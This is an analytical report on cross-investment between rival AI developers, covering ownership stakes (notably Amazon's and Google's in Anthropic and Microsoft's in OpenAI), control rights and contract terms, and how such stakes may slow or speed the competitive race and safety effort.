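# Cross-investment between rival AI developers and its effects on racing incentives

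## What cross-investment is and why it might change a race

Several large technology companies that build AI models also own parts of the developers they compete with. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Amazon and Google together owned 28% of the company, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the same business customers, and Amazon sells its Nova models. Both companies also rent Anthropic the chips it runs on and resell Claude for a fee. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

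Cross-investment means that an AI developer or its parent company (the investor) owns part of a competing developer (the investee). This matters to shareholders, and also to anyone who worries that AI companies are racing each other at the expense of safety. A company that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins, but it has usually also given that rival a lot of money. It is hard to say in advance whether the race then slows down or speeds up, and the effect may differ between the two companies.

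### What counts as racing

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the term "technological race" for a contest in which several companies try to develop the same technology and the first to succeed earns the most. The paper also explains how such a race erodes safety. If one company moves money and staff from safety testing to faster development, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places get worse, which gives them a reason to make the same cut. If they all make it, they end up in roughly the places they started from, each with a riskier system than before. OpenAI expresses a similar worry in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

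The argument only works if there is an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues do not take for granted. Latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and wait until the market and the rules are clearer, and in some industries this outweighs any head start. But companies may also race without a finishing line, competing to stay ahead year after year, and they will still want to hurry if the gap between them is small. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which make safety failures expensive in established industries. They think these pressures are weaker in AI.

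A racing incentive is what a developer expects to gain by spending more, moving faster or taking less care to get ahead of a rival. Definitions often combine these three behaviors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes competitive dynamics as rapid development, deployment and application of AI systems for advantage, which raises the risk of unsafe releases. Considering each behavior separately is more useful when assessing a stake in a rival.

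A developer could spend faster on chips, staff and research to get a more capable model sooner, but still delay releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of whether AI firms can sustain a slower pace, includes a lag between the capabilities a firm has internally and those it has released. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond.

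A policy can change how much safety work developers do without changing their speed, even though both draw on the same resources. In the model that Gan (2026) sets out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, research into more capable models and safety research. Gan's example of such a policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. In the model, audits of this kind can lower risk by raising safety effort, but each developer still gains just as much from speeding up. In Gan's illustrative scenario, requiring every developer to put a quarter of its compute into safety reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common rule on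 the pace of research reduces it to about 4%. These numbers follow from assumed inputs and are not a forecast, but they show why a bigger safety budget is poor evidence that a race has slowed.

A stake in a rival can have mixed effects on a race. An investor that earns a fee on each sale of the investee's model may feel less pressure to release its own model quickly, while still spending heavily on research. The investee can use the new capital to buy more chips and hire more safety researchers at the same time.

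### Who owns part of whom, and who decides

Ownership can link rivals in three ways. With a one-way stake, one developer owns part of another but not the reverse. Amazon, for example, has a stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic has none in Amazon. With mutual stakes, each of two rivals owns part of the other. With common ownership, an investor that builds no models itself, such as an index fund, holds shares in several competitors.

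The pattern of ownership determines who has a reason to care about a rival's profits. Only the investor does under a one-way stake, while both companies do under mutual stakes. A common owner cares about the combined profits of all its holdings, but this affects the companies' decisions only if their managers take that owner's wishes into account. De Haas and Paha (2020), in *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion*, compared standard formulas for ownership between firms and for common ownership, and found that both affected competition in the same direction. However, the common owner in their paper is a majority shareholder of one firm who buys a minority share in the other, and so can give orders to at least one of them. An index fund with a few percent of each company cannot, so applying the result to index funds requires further argument.

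Companies do not always fit one pattern. Microsoft builds its own models and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a cross-investor in each. In the competition between those two, its position is roughly that of a common owner.

Cross-investment also differs from a takeover because it leaves the investee in the race, under its own management and often with more resources than before. When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind stopped being a rival. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google came close to the same result without a purchase when they hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI and paid to license the start-ups' technology.

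How far an investee remains under its own management depends on the investor's control rights, which economists distinguish from its economic interest. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets up a framework for analysing partial stakes by analogy with mergers, and treats financial interest and corporate control as separate elements. An economic interest is the share of a company's profits or value that an owner receives, whether or not the owner can vote. A control right is any power to influence the company's decisions, and may come from votes, board seats, vetoes or contract terms such as exclusivity. An economic interest gives the investor a reason to want the investee to behave in a certain way, but without a control right the investor can act on that reason only by changing its own behaviour.

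Anthropic's share structure separates economic rights from voting power almost completely. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Class N shares carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. A single Class F share, owned by a company the co-founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights.

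A silent stake is a minority holding that gives the investor an economic interest but no control rights. A stake in non-voting shares is not necessarily silent, because a contract can give the investor influence that the shares do not. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the agreements gave the investors rights of consultation, control and exclusivity to varying degrees. When a prospectus describes shares as "non-voting", the investor's contractual rights therefore still need to be checked.

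### From one stake to many

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Google invested about $550 million in Anthropic in 2023, then promised up to $2 billion more that October. Amazon also invested in Anthropic that year. All three investors run cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, and all three partnerships reportedly required the developer to spend billions on the investor's cloud. A spending commitment is a contract to pay a supplier a minimum sum over a period, often whether or not the buyer uses the capacity. In a compute-for-equity deal, a supplier of chips or cloud computing takes shares in a developer that makes such a commitment.

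In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over their agreements and explain the strategy behind them. Its staff published their findings a year later. By then the three investors had put in more than $20 billion. Amazon had just doubled its investment in Anthropic, which had agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's chips.

Most of the money in Anthropic came after that. The FTC staff's study cited publicly reported investments of $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. By the day of the listing, according to Lichtenberg, the totals were about $18 billion and $33 billion. Investors' stakes in rival developers had also begun to overlap. Microsoft, which had first invested in OpenAI seven years earlier, bought Anthropic shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing, as did the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Anthropic warned its new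 shareholders that cloud companies might give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested".

### Why a stake should slow the race, and why it should speed it up

A simple example shows how cross-investment might slow a race. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. Without any stake, winning is worth 100 more than losing to each of them. Now suppose one developer owns 15% of the other. If it loses, it still collects 15, so winning is worth only 85 more than losing, and it should be willing to spend and risk somewhat less to win. If it owned all of its rival, winning would be worth no more than losing. The investee's incentive does not change, because it owns none of the investor and winning is still worth the full 100 to it.

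Askell and colleagues also give this expectation some support. Among the factors that make cooperation on safety more likely, they list limited losses for a company that shows restraint when others do not, and limited gains from exploiting others' restraint. Owning shares in a rival reduces both the loss and the gain. If the investor holds back and the rival pulls ahead, the investor recovers part of its loss through its shares, and if it exploits the rival's caution, it lowers the value of its own stake.

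Cross-investment has two obvious weaknesses. A 15% stake leaves 85% of the incentive to race in place, and it pays out only if the investor backed the winning rival. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would do little for Amazon if OpenAI won.

Cross-investment could speed up a race by giving developers what they need to train larger models sooner. The developers in the FTC staff's study received capital and discounted computing power. The investors expected to move faster too. In an internal document that FTC staff quoted in a post about the study, one investor worried about waiting for its own models to mature and wrote that a partnership would let it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". Another passage records a company's belief that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to stay ahead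 of competitors. These passages describe what companies hoped for and don't establish how much faster anyone went, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the investors bought their stakes so they could slow down.

Both expectations can hold at once, for different companies. De Haas and Paha show how this can happen even when no money or know-how changes hands. In their model of two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, the investor cuts its output to protect the value of its stake in the investee, and the investee produces more. If the firms instead compete on price with distinguishable products, the investor raises its price and the investee raises its own in response. The effect on an AI race therefore depends largely on whether research behaves more like output or more like prices. Gan's model of AI developers is closer to the pricing case, because when one developer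 holds back, its rivals also slow down, but by less. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is structured and need not reinforce the restraint.

Suppose, nonetheless, that a stake slows the investor and speeds up the investee. The effect on the race then depends on which of them was ahead. The investor that worried about its own immature models had little lead to give up, and its money went to a developer from which it hoped to learn. Judged by spending and speed, that combination suggests a faster race. Safety work could increase or decrease. Askell and colleagues, drawing on research into races without a finishing line, note that the further ahead a front-runner is, the less incentive it has to trade safety for speed. An investee whose funding puts it well ahead of its rivals therefore has room to take more care, but if the money only brings it level with the leaders,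 the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

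## Find out who owns what

How much a stake in a rival weakens an investor's incentive to race depends on the stake's size, but published figures for the same stake can differ widely. Reports published in 2026 listed Amazon's stake in Anthropic as 14.6%, 14.7%, 19.7% and 23.6%, and a contract mentions a limit of 12%. The reported figures differ mainly because their sources counted different shares on different dates.

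### Which documents to trust

The best source on who owns a company's shares is its final prospectus, which the company must publish before it sells shares to the public. US securities law makes the company liable for material errors in the prospectus. The prospectus also gives the total number of shares, which is needed to convert a shareholding into a percentage.

Draft filings are less reliable than final ones. Anthropic's draft of 17 November 2026 put Amazon at 14.7% and Google at 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Those figures were based on investors buying 825 million shares at $74, the middle of the expected price range. The final version, two days later, had 980 million shares at $83 and put the stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%. Google's stake fell further because Google had promised a fixed $10 billion, which would have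 bought 135 million shares at $74 but only bought 120 million at $83.

The list of principal owners in a US prospectus can leave out major investors, even in the final version. Anthropic's list covers only holders of voting securities, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Adding it Up*, a newsletter analysis of the filings. Amazon and Google, two of the largest owners, hold non-voting stock, so their stakes appear elsewhere in the document. It is safer to search the whole prospectus for an investor's name, including the notes to the accounts and the contracts attached as exhibits. Rijo (2026) counted 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including several conversion prices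 and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's money.

The next place to look is the investors' own quarterly and annual reports. These are the best source for sums invested, because they separate money paid from money promised, but they don't always name the investee. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found eighteen ties, counting a shareholding and a supply contract with the same company as two. Both sides named the other in only four. Amazon names Anthropic in its quarterly report, but Microsoft does not name it in its 2026 filings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, attributes its gains "largely" to "a private company" and never names Anthropic in its reports, although Google owns more than an eighth of it.

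Unlisted developers publish no prospectus, so information about who owns them has to come from their own statements, court documents and the press. These sources can be fairly accurate. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents, and that Amazon's stake was in the mid-to-high teens, according to estimates from Amazon's filings. The figure for Google was close. The estimate for Amazon was too high for the shares it held when Anthropic listed and too low for its shares and convertible notes combined.

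### Anthropic's owners

Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares on terms fixed in advance. It lent $8 billion this way between 2023 and 2025, and had exchanged part of the notes for non-voting preferred stock by spring 2026. It then bought $10 billion of preferred stock for cash in two purchases, bringing its total investment to $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on Amazon's reports.

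When Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, Amazon still held Anthropic notes with a face value of $6.2 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, found from the final prospectus that these notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. That average combines two prices, about $2.09 and $5.05, depending on the year of the loan (Technopolis News, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*, 2026).

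Amazon's notes for 293 million shares converted at the listing. Notes for the other 1.55 billion shares did not, because a 12% ownership cap limits how many Amazon can exchange at any moment, and Amazon chose not to waive it. These became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic repays in cash any that remain at maturity. Amazon's preferred stock also converted, so it held 1.94 billion shares after the listing, or 14.6% of the company.

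Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic despite a 12% cap, probably because the contract measures its stake against a total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' options. Amazon's former preferred stock alone came to 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of the 13.2 billion outstanding after the offering. If the cap applied to the outstanding shares, no notes could have converted, yet some converted into 293 million shares. If Amazon converted right up to the limit, the contract's total is about 16.1 billion shares. This falls between the 13.2 billion outstanding and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors reached by adding the further shares that Anthropic's plans and contracts could create. Only the definition in the note agreement would settle the question.

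The cap is a poor guide to what Amazon stands to gain. While the stock trades above $3.37, the rollover notes convert into a fixed number of shares, so they rise in value with the share price much as shares do. The prospectus puts Amazon's holding at 23.6% if every note converts. That calculation adds Amazon's new shares to the total but leaves out everyone else's options and unissued stock. Measured against the 18.1 billion count, Amazon's shares and notes are about 19% of the total, and Google's stake falls to just under 10%. For judging incentives, a range of 19% to 24% describes Amazon's position better than 14.6%, provided Amazon can convert the notes before they mature. It can make room under the cap by selling some of its shares.

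Google owned 1.65 billion shares before the listing and bought another 120 million in the private placement, a sale of non-voting shares to selected companies at the public price. Its 1.77 billion shares give it 13.4% of Anthropic, and a contract caps its stake at 14.99%. Google has paid about $33 billion, nearly twice as much as Amazon, for a slightly smaller stake.

Seven companies paid a total of $26 billion in the placement. Google and Nvidia put in $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. At $83 a share, the whole placement came to only 2.37% of the company. Nvidia's $10 billion bought 0.91%, and Microsoft's $1 billion bought 0.09%, which can hardly affect how hard Microsoft competes. These percentages don't include any shares the companies acquired in earlier private rounds.

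When the offering closed on 20 November, after the prospectus was published, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriting banks had bought all 147 million extra shares available to them. This slightly dilutes every other owner's stake, leaving Amazon with about 14.5% and Google with about 13.3%.

At the listing price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Lichtenberg puts their combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion, net of what they had paid. That excludes Amazon's unconverted notes, which would add about $128 billion. The investors had already recorded some of the gain in their accounts. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on its private holdings between January and September 2026, most of them from Anthropic, and Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on a private company it did not name.

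### Owners of the other developers

Amazon also owns part of OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026 it paid $15 billion for OpenAI preferred stock and promised to buy $35 billion more, according to its quarterly report (Amazon, 2026). It must buy the rest once OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, but the obligation lapses if Amazon has not invested the money by the end of 2028. OpenAI announced the funding round at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, so $15 billion should have bought a little under 2%, and the full $50 billion would buy about 6%. Amazon would therefore recover something if OpenAI beat Anthropic, though far less than it would gain if Anthropic beat OpenAI.

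Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is much larger. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft put its holding at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion and had paid $11.6 billion of it by the end of September 2025, according to its quarterly report. OpenAI has since issued more shares, including those it sold to Amazon, so Microsoft's percentage will have fallen unless it bought more. The Japanese investment company SoftBank reported owning about 11% of OpenAI at the end of December 2025. In February 2026, SoftBank and Nvidia each agreed to invest another $30 billion.

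xAI, which makes the Grok models, no longer has separate shareholders to look up. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and anyone who owns SpaceX shares now has an interest in xAI. Google became a SpaceX shareholder in January 2015, when it and the fund manager Fidelity together paid $1 billion for just under 10%. To the extent that Google has kept those shares, it has a stake in a third developer of frontier models besides its own business and Anthropic. It made the investment before xAI existed, which shows that cross-investment can arise from a merger that the investor had no part in planning. SpaceX now files a prospectus and quarterly reports, so its filings are the place to check Google's present holding.

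ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, was the largest outside investor in the French developer Mistral's September 2025 funding round, paying €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. This is not cross-investment, because ASML does not sell AI models. Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested in Mistral, though Microsoft put in only €15 million, in 2024.

In China, the technology groups Alibaba and Tencent develop their own models and have invested in many of the start-ups that compete with them. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, bought about 36% of Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, for around $800 million, according to its annual report for the year to March 2024. Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models, has also invested in Moonshot. Both groups invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and so had to disclose their main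 shareholders. Moonshot has raised money several times since 2024, so Alibaba's stake may now be well below 36%, but its original stake was proportionally much larger than Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic.

The table gives the most informative figure for each holding and the date it applies to. The Anthropic figures come from the final prospectus and predate the banks taking up their extra shares. Rows dated 2025 or earlier are starting points for a search and need checking before they are used in a calculation.

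| Investor | Developer | Share owned | Sum paid | Votes | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% (23.6% if all notes convert) | $18bn | No | Lichtenberg, Nov 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | $33bn | No | Lichtenberg, Nov 2026 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | 0.91% from placement | $10bn | No | Cape Fear Advisors, Nov 2026 |
| AMD | Anthropic | 0.23% from placement | $2.5bn | No | Cape Fear Advisors, Nov 2026 |
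| Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft | Anthropic | 0.09% each from placement | $1bn each | No | Cape Fear Advisors, Nov 2026 |
| TSMC Partners | Anthropic | 0.05% from placement | $0.5bn | No | Cape Fear Advisors, Nov 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% | $11.6bn | Not given | Microsoft's statement and quarterly report, autumn 2025 |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 11% | Not given | Not given | SoftBank's statement, Dec 2025 |
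| Amazon | OpenAI | Just under 2% (estimate) | $15bn | Not given | Amazon, Mar 2026 |
| Google | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Under 10%, jointly with Fidelity | $1bn jointly | Not given | Purchase announcement, Jan 2015 |
| ASML | Mistral | About 11% | €1.3bn | Not given | ASML's statement, Sept 2025 |
| Alibaba | Moonshot | About 36% | About $0.8bn | Not given | Alibaba's annual report, Mar 2024 |

### Investors with shares in several rivals

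Some shareholders care less about which developer wins because they own parts of several. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. It also publishes its own models, which technically makes it a cross-investor. But it earns most of its money from chips, so it is closer to a common owner that profits when all the developers spend more.

Venture capital firms and state investment funds are common owners in the full sense. Anthropic said that Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led its $65 billion funding round in May 2026. Sequoia had earlier backed OpenAI and xAI, and Altimeter and Dragoneer had both invested in OpenAI. MGX, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in all three developers.

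The size of these holdings is hard to establish because private funds do not have to publish what they own, and funding announcements usually name the leading investors but not the amount each invested. US mutual funds are an exception, since they must regularly report their holdings, including shares in private companies. Index funds already own Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and they will also buy Anthropic's shares now that it has listed. Common ownership of AI developers will therefore spread without anyone deciding to invest in rivals.

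### Where published figures go wrong

The most common error is counting promised money as money paid. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) distinguished the $5 billion that Amazon was investing in April from a further $20 billion it might invest over time. Adding both to Amazon's earlier $8 billion gives $33 billion, but Amazon had paid $18 billion by the end of June. The remaining $15 billion becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to draw on it. After the listing, Amazon receives common stock for any money drawn, so its stake could still grow.

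Investors can also take a long time to buy the shares they have committed to buying. Nvidia reported in late 2025 that it had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors infers that this was the same $10 billion Nvidia spent in the placement, in which case the money arrived about a year later. AMD's $2.5 billion fulfilled only part of a commitment of up to $5 billion.

Ignoring notes and warrants understates ownership, sometimes by a lot. Amazon's notes, for example, would convert into almost as many shares as it already holds. Warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can also give a customer a stake in its supplier. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company. OpenAI earns them as it buys AMD's chips and meets other targets, so it could become a large shareholder in AMD, which also owns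 a small part of Anthropic.

The stake an investor gains from a purchase is the amount paid divided by the valuation at the time, adjusted for any shares issued later. In April 2026 Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic shares at a $350 billion valuation, which gave it about 1.4% of the company. Dividing the same $5 billion by the following month's valuation of $965 billion would wrongly give only 0.5%.

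Working backwards from the value in an investor's accounts is also risky. Amazon valued its Anthropic stock and notes at a combined $190.4 billion in June 2026. The brokerage INDmoney divided that by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation and got 19.7%, which it described as an implied estimate, warning that the notes were subject to a cap. The figure still understated Amazon's interest at the time, because Amazon valued its holdings below the price of the latest funding round. Investors in that round had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, so a $965 billion valuation implied about 16.4 billion shares. Amazon's stock and notes represented 3.48 billion of these, or about 21%.

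Two companies can value the same instrument differently on the same day. On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic convertible notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Both figures were estimates, because nobody traded the notes. Both companies reported the same number of shares that the notes convert into, so an ownership calculation should start from share counts wherever a company has published them.

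## Find out who can decide

The size of an investor's stake is a poor guide to its power over the company. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic but has no votes. Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI either, yet for years OpenAI could not change its corporate structure without Microsoft's approval.

The most formal control rights are in the investee's charter, which determines who votes and who chooses the directors. Contracts can add other rights, and companies often keep parts of these contracts secret. An investor can also have influence without any rights if the investee cannot easily do without the investor's chips, customers or money.

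### Votes and directors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three classes of stock besides the cloud companies' non-voting Class N shares and the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. Two of the three are Class A, which the public buys and which carries one vote per share, and Class E, which employees other than the founders receive and which carries votes on only a few matters.

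The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the Class T shares. These have no economic rights, but they let the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' 50.1% is enough to elect the rest, so neither Amazon nor Google can vote anyone onto the board.

The balance between the founders and the trust is less settled. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Control of Anthropic may therefore pass from the founders and employees to the trust, but neither arrangement gives the cloud companies any control.

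Amazon and Google cannot turn their own shares into voting ones, because Class N shares generally become Class A shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A large sale by Amazon would create many new votes, but the buyers would share the 49.9% of the vote that the founders' company does not have. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law still gives Class N holders a vote on some matters, such as charter changes that would damage the rights of that class.

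The caps on the two companies' stakes have little to do with control, since the shares they limit have no ordinary votes. EconoTimes reported that under Google's purchase agreement, any money that would have taken Google over its cap would go into a note instead of shares.

### Board links and vetoes at OpenAI

An investor without votes can still share a director with the company it invests in. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. A shared director hears both companies' plans and can argue for one company's interests at the other, so competition law restricts some of these arrangements.

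An observer attends board meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. According to the FTC staff's study, a spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information and that OpenAI would hold regular meetings for its partners. When an investor gives up a board seat, it is worth asking what access replaces it.

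Microsoft's strongest formal power over OpenAI was a veto. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies, including an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019. Under the partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of the limited partners who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of them alone. GeekWire's list of these decisions includes changes to OpenAI's structure, distributions to partners, mergers and dissolution, but not choosing the chief executive or releasing a model.

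This veto became important in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" but that its approval rights covered the change. That October, the companies reached an agreement that extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also gave up rights in the deal, so it is hard to say how much its consent was worth. But the veto over corporate structure clearly put Microsoft in a strong position to negotiate other terms.

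### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. None of the six directors had a financial stake in the company (Fortune, 2023), and no investor had power at board level. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but could not prevent or delay the dismissal.

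Microsoft did not need votes to respond. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and key members of the team. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the shares they stood to lose would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella later testified that he did not prefer this outcome, but that it would have been worse if "all these people leave and they go to our competition". He also called publicly for changes to OpenAI's governance.

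Many OpenAI employees had already told Altman that they would resign. Microsoft's offer made that threat more credible because they could continue their work there, with the chips they needed. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, as did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had supported the dismissal. In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, Meyer (2023) described the result as nearly ideal for the company.

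Microsoft also had a say in who replaced them. While Altman was negotiating his return, he discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire published the names after the court released them in May 2026. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. He testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI later appointed her.

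However, Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought the economist Larry Summers was too risky a choice, but Summers became a director anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Nadella had a reason to play down Microsoft's influence, and Musk's lawyers had a reason to select the documents that made it look strongest. The messages show that Altman wanted Microsoft's agreement before he settled on a board, but not whether he would have returned without Microsoft's help. The employees' threat to leave might have been enough to bring him back.

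Voting rights mattered on the first day of this episode, when the board acted without consulting Microsoft, although the episode is sometimes cited as proof that they don't matter. Over the next four days, Microsoft's money and computing power mattered more. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his board candidates had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He used his influence to keep OpenAI's team together and to keep people with ties to Google and Amazon off its board, and neither aim would have slowed OpenAI down.

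Microsoft had influenced the pace of OpenAI's business before then through the prospect of further investment. According to Murati's 2022 notes, which GeekWire also describes, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders needed to see that revenue before they could justify investing up to $10 billion more. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when he would like OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. OpenAI launched the paid version within weeks, though Altman's own reason for hurrying was a shortage of capacity.

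An investor that provides money in stages can speed up a developer without the right to give it orders. The revenue targets attached to some of Google's investment in Anthropic could have the same effect.

### What contracts can add

The FTC staff's study is a good guide to what such contracts contain because it draws on the companies' own documents. It covers documents up to September 2024, and staff left out details that would have revealed which company agreed to some of the terms. A regulator or board member can therefore use the findings as a guide to what to look for, but not as a description of Anthropic's current contracts with Amazon or Google.

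At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. A developer can ignore advice, and notice alone does not let the investor stop a decision. But notice gives an investor that competes with the developer time to object or to change its own plans. Staff found that the companies had used these rights to differing extents.

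Exclusivity terms require a developer to buy from one supplier or sell through one channel. OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and confirmed this in 2023, so it could not turn to another cloud company when Microsoft had too few chips. Several of the partnerships the staff examined also restricted the developer's ability to share the partnership's benefits with other cloud companies.

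A parity clause requires the developer to treat its partner at least as well as it treats other sellers, including itself. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or attract customers to its own service by offering substantially better models. One cloud company had sought parity in features, prices, marketing and sales commissions, according to an internal document that marked simultaneous release as the company's "core ask".

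This kind of clause lets the developer train models as fast as it likes, but makes the release date depend partly on its partner's engineers. If they are slow to get a model running, the developer has to wait. An investor with a competing model could benefit from the delay, though it would also lose income from selling the investee's model. Anyone reviewing such a clause should check whether it sets a deadline after which the developer may go ahead alone.

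The current agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI has an exception of this sort. OpenAI's products must appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities", according to Microsoft (2026). On a literal reading, both conditions must hold, so Microsoft could delay a release by refusing to support a product it was able to support. The companies may have intended something else, and the contract may be clearer than the announcement.

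The FTC staff also found that, under the partnerships, the cloud company could still buy the developer outright. Some companies discussed this in internal documents, and some were less receptive than others. If an investor has an option to buy the rest of the company, or the first right to match another bidder, its current stake understates the control it could acquire.

### The restriction on Microsoft's own research

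The company receiving the money in a cross-investment can also hold control rights. For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft restricted Microsoft's own work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that performs at a human level across most tasks.

The companies' own statements confirm the restriction only indirectly. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) published the same list of changes to their partnership, including that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The earlier wording and the date the restriction began are not in the list and come from press reports.

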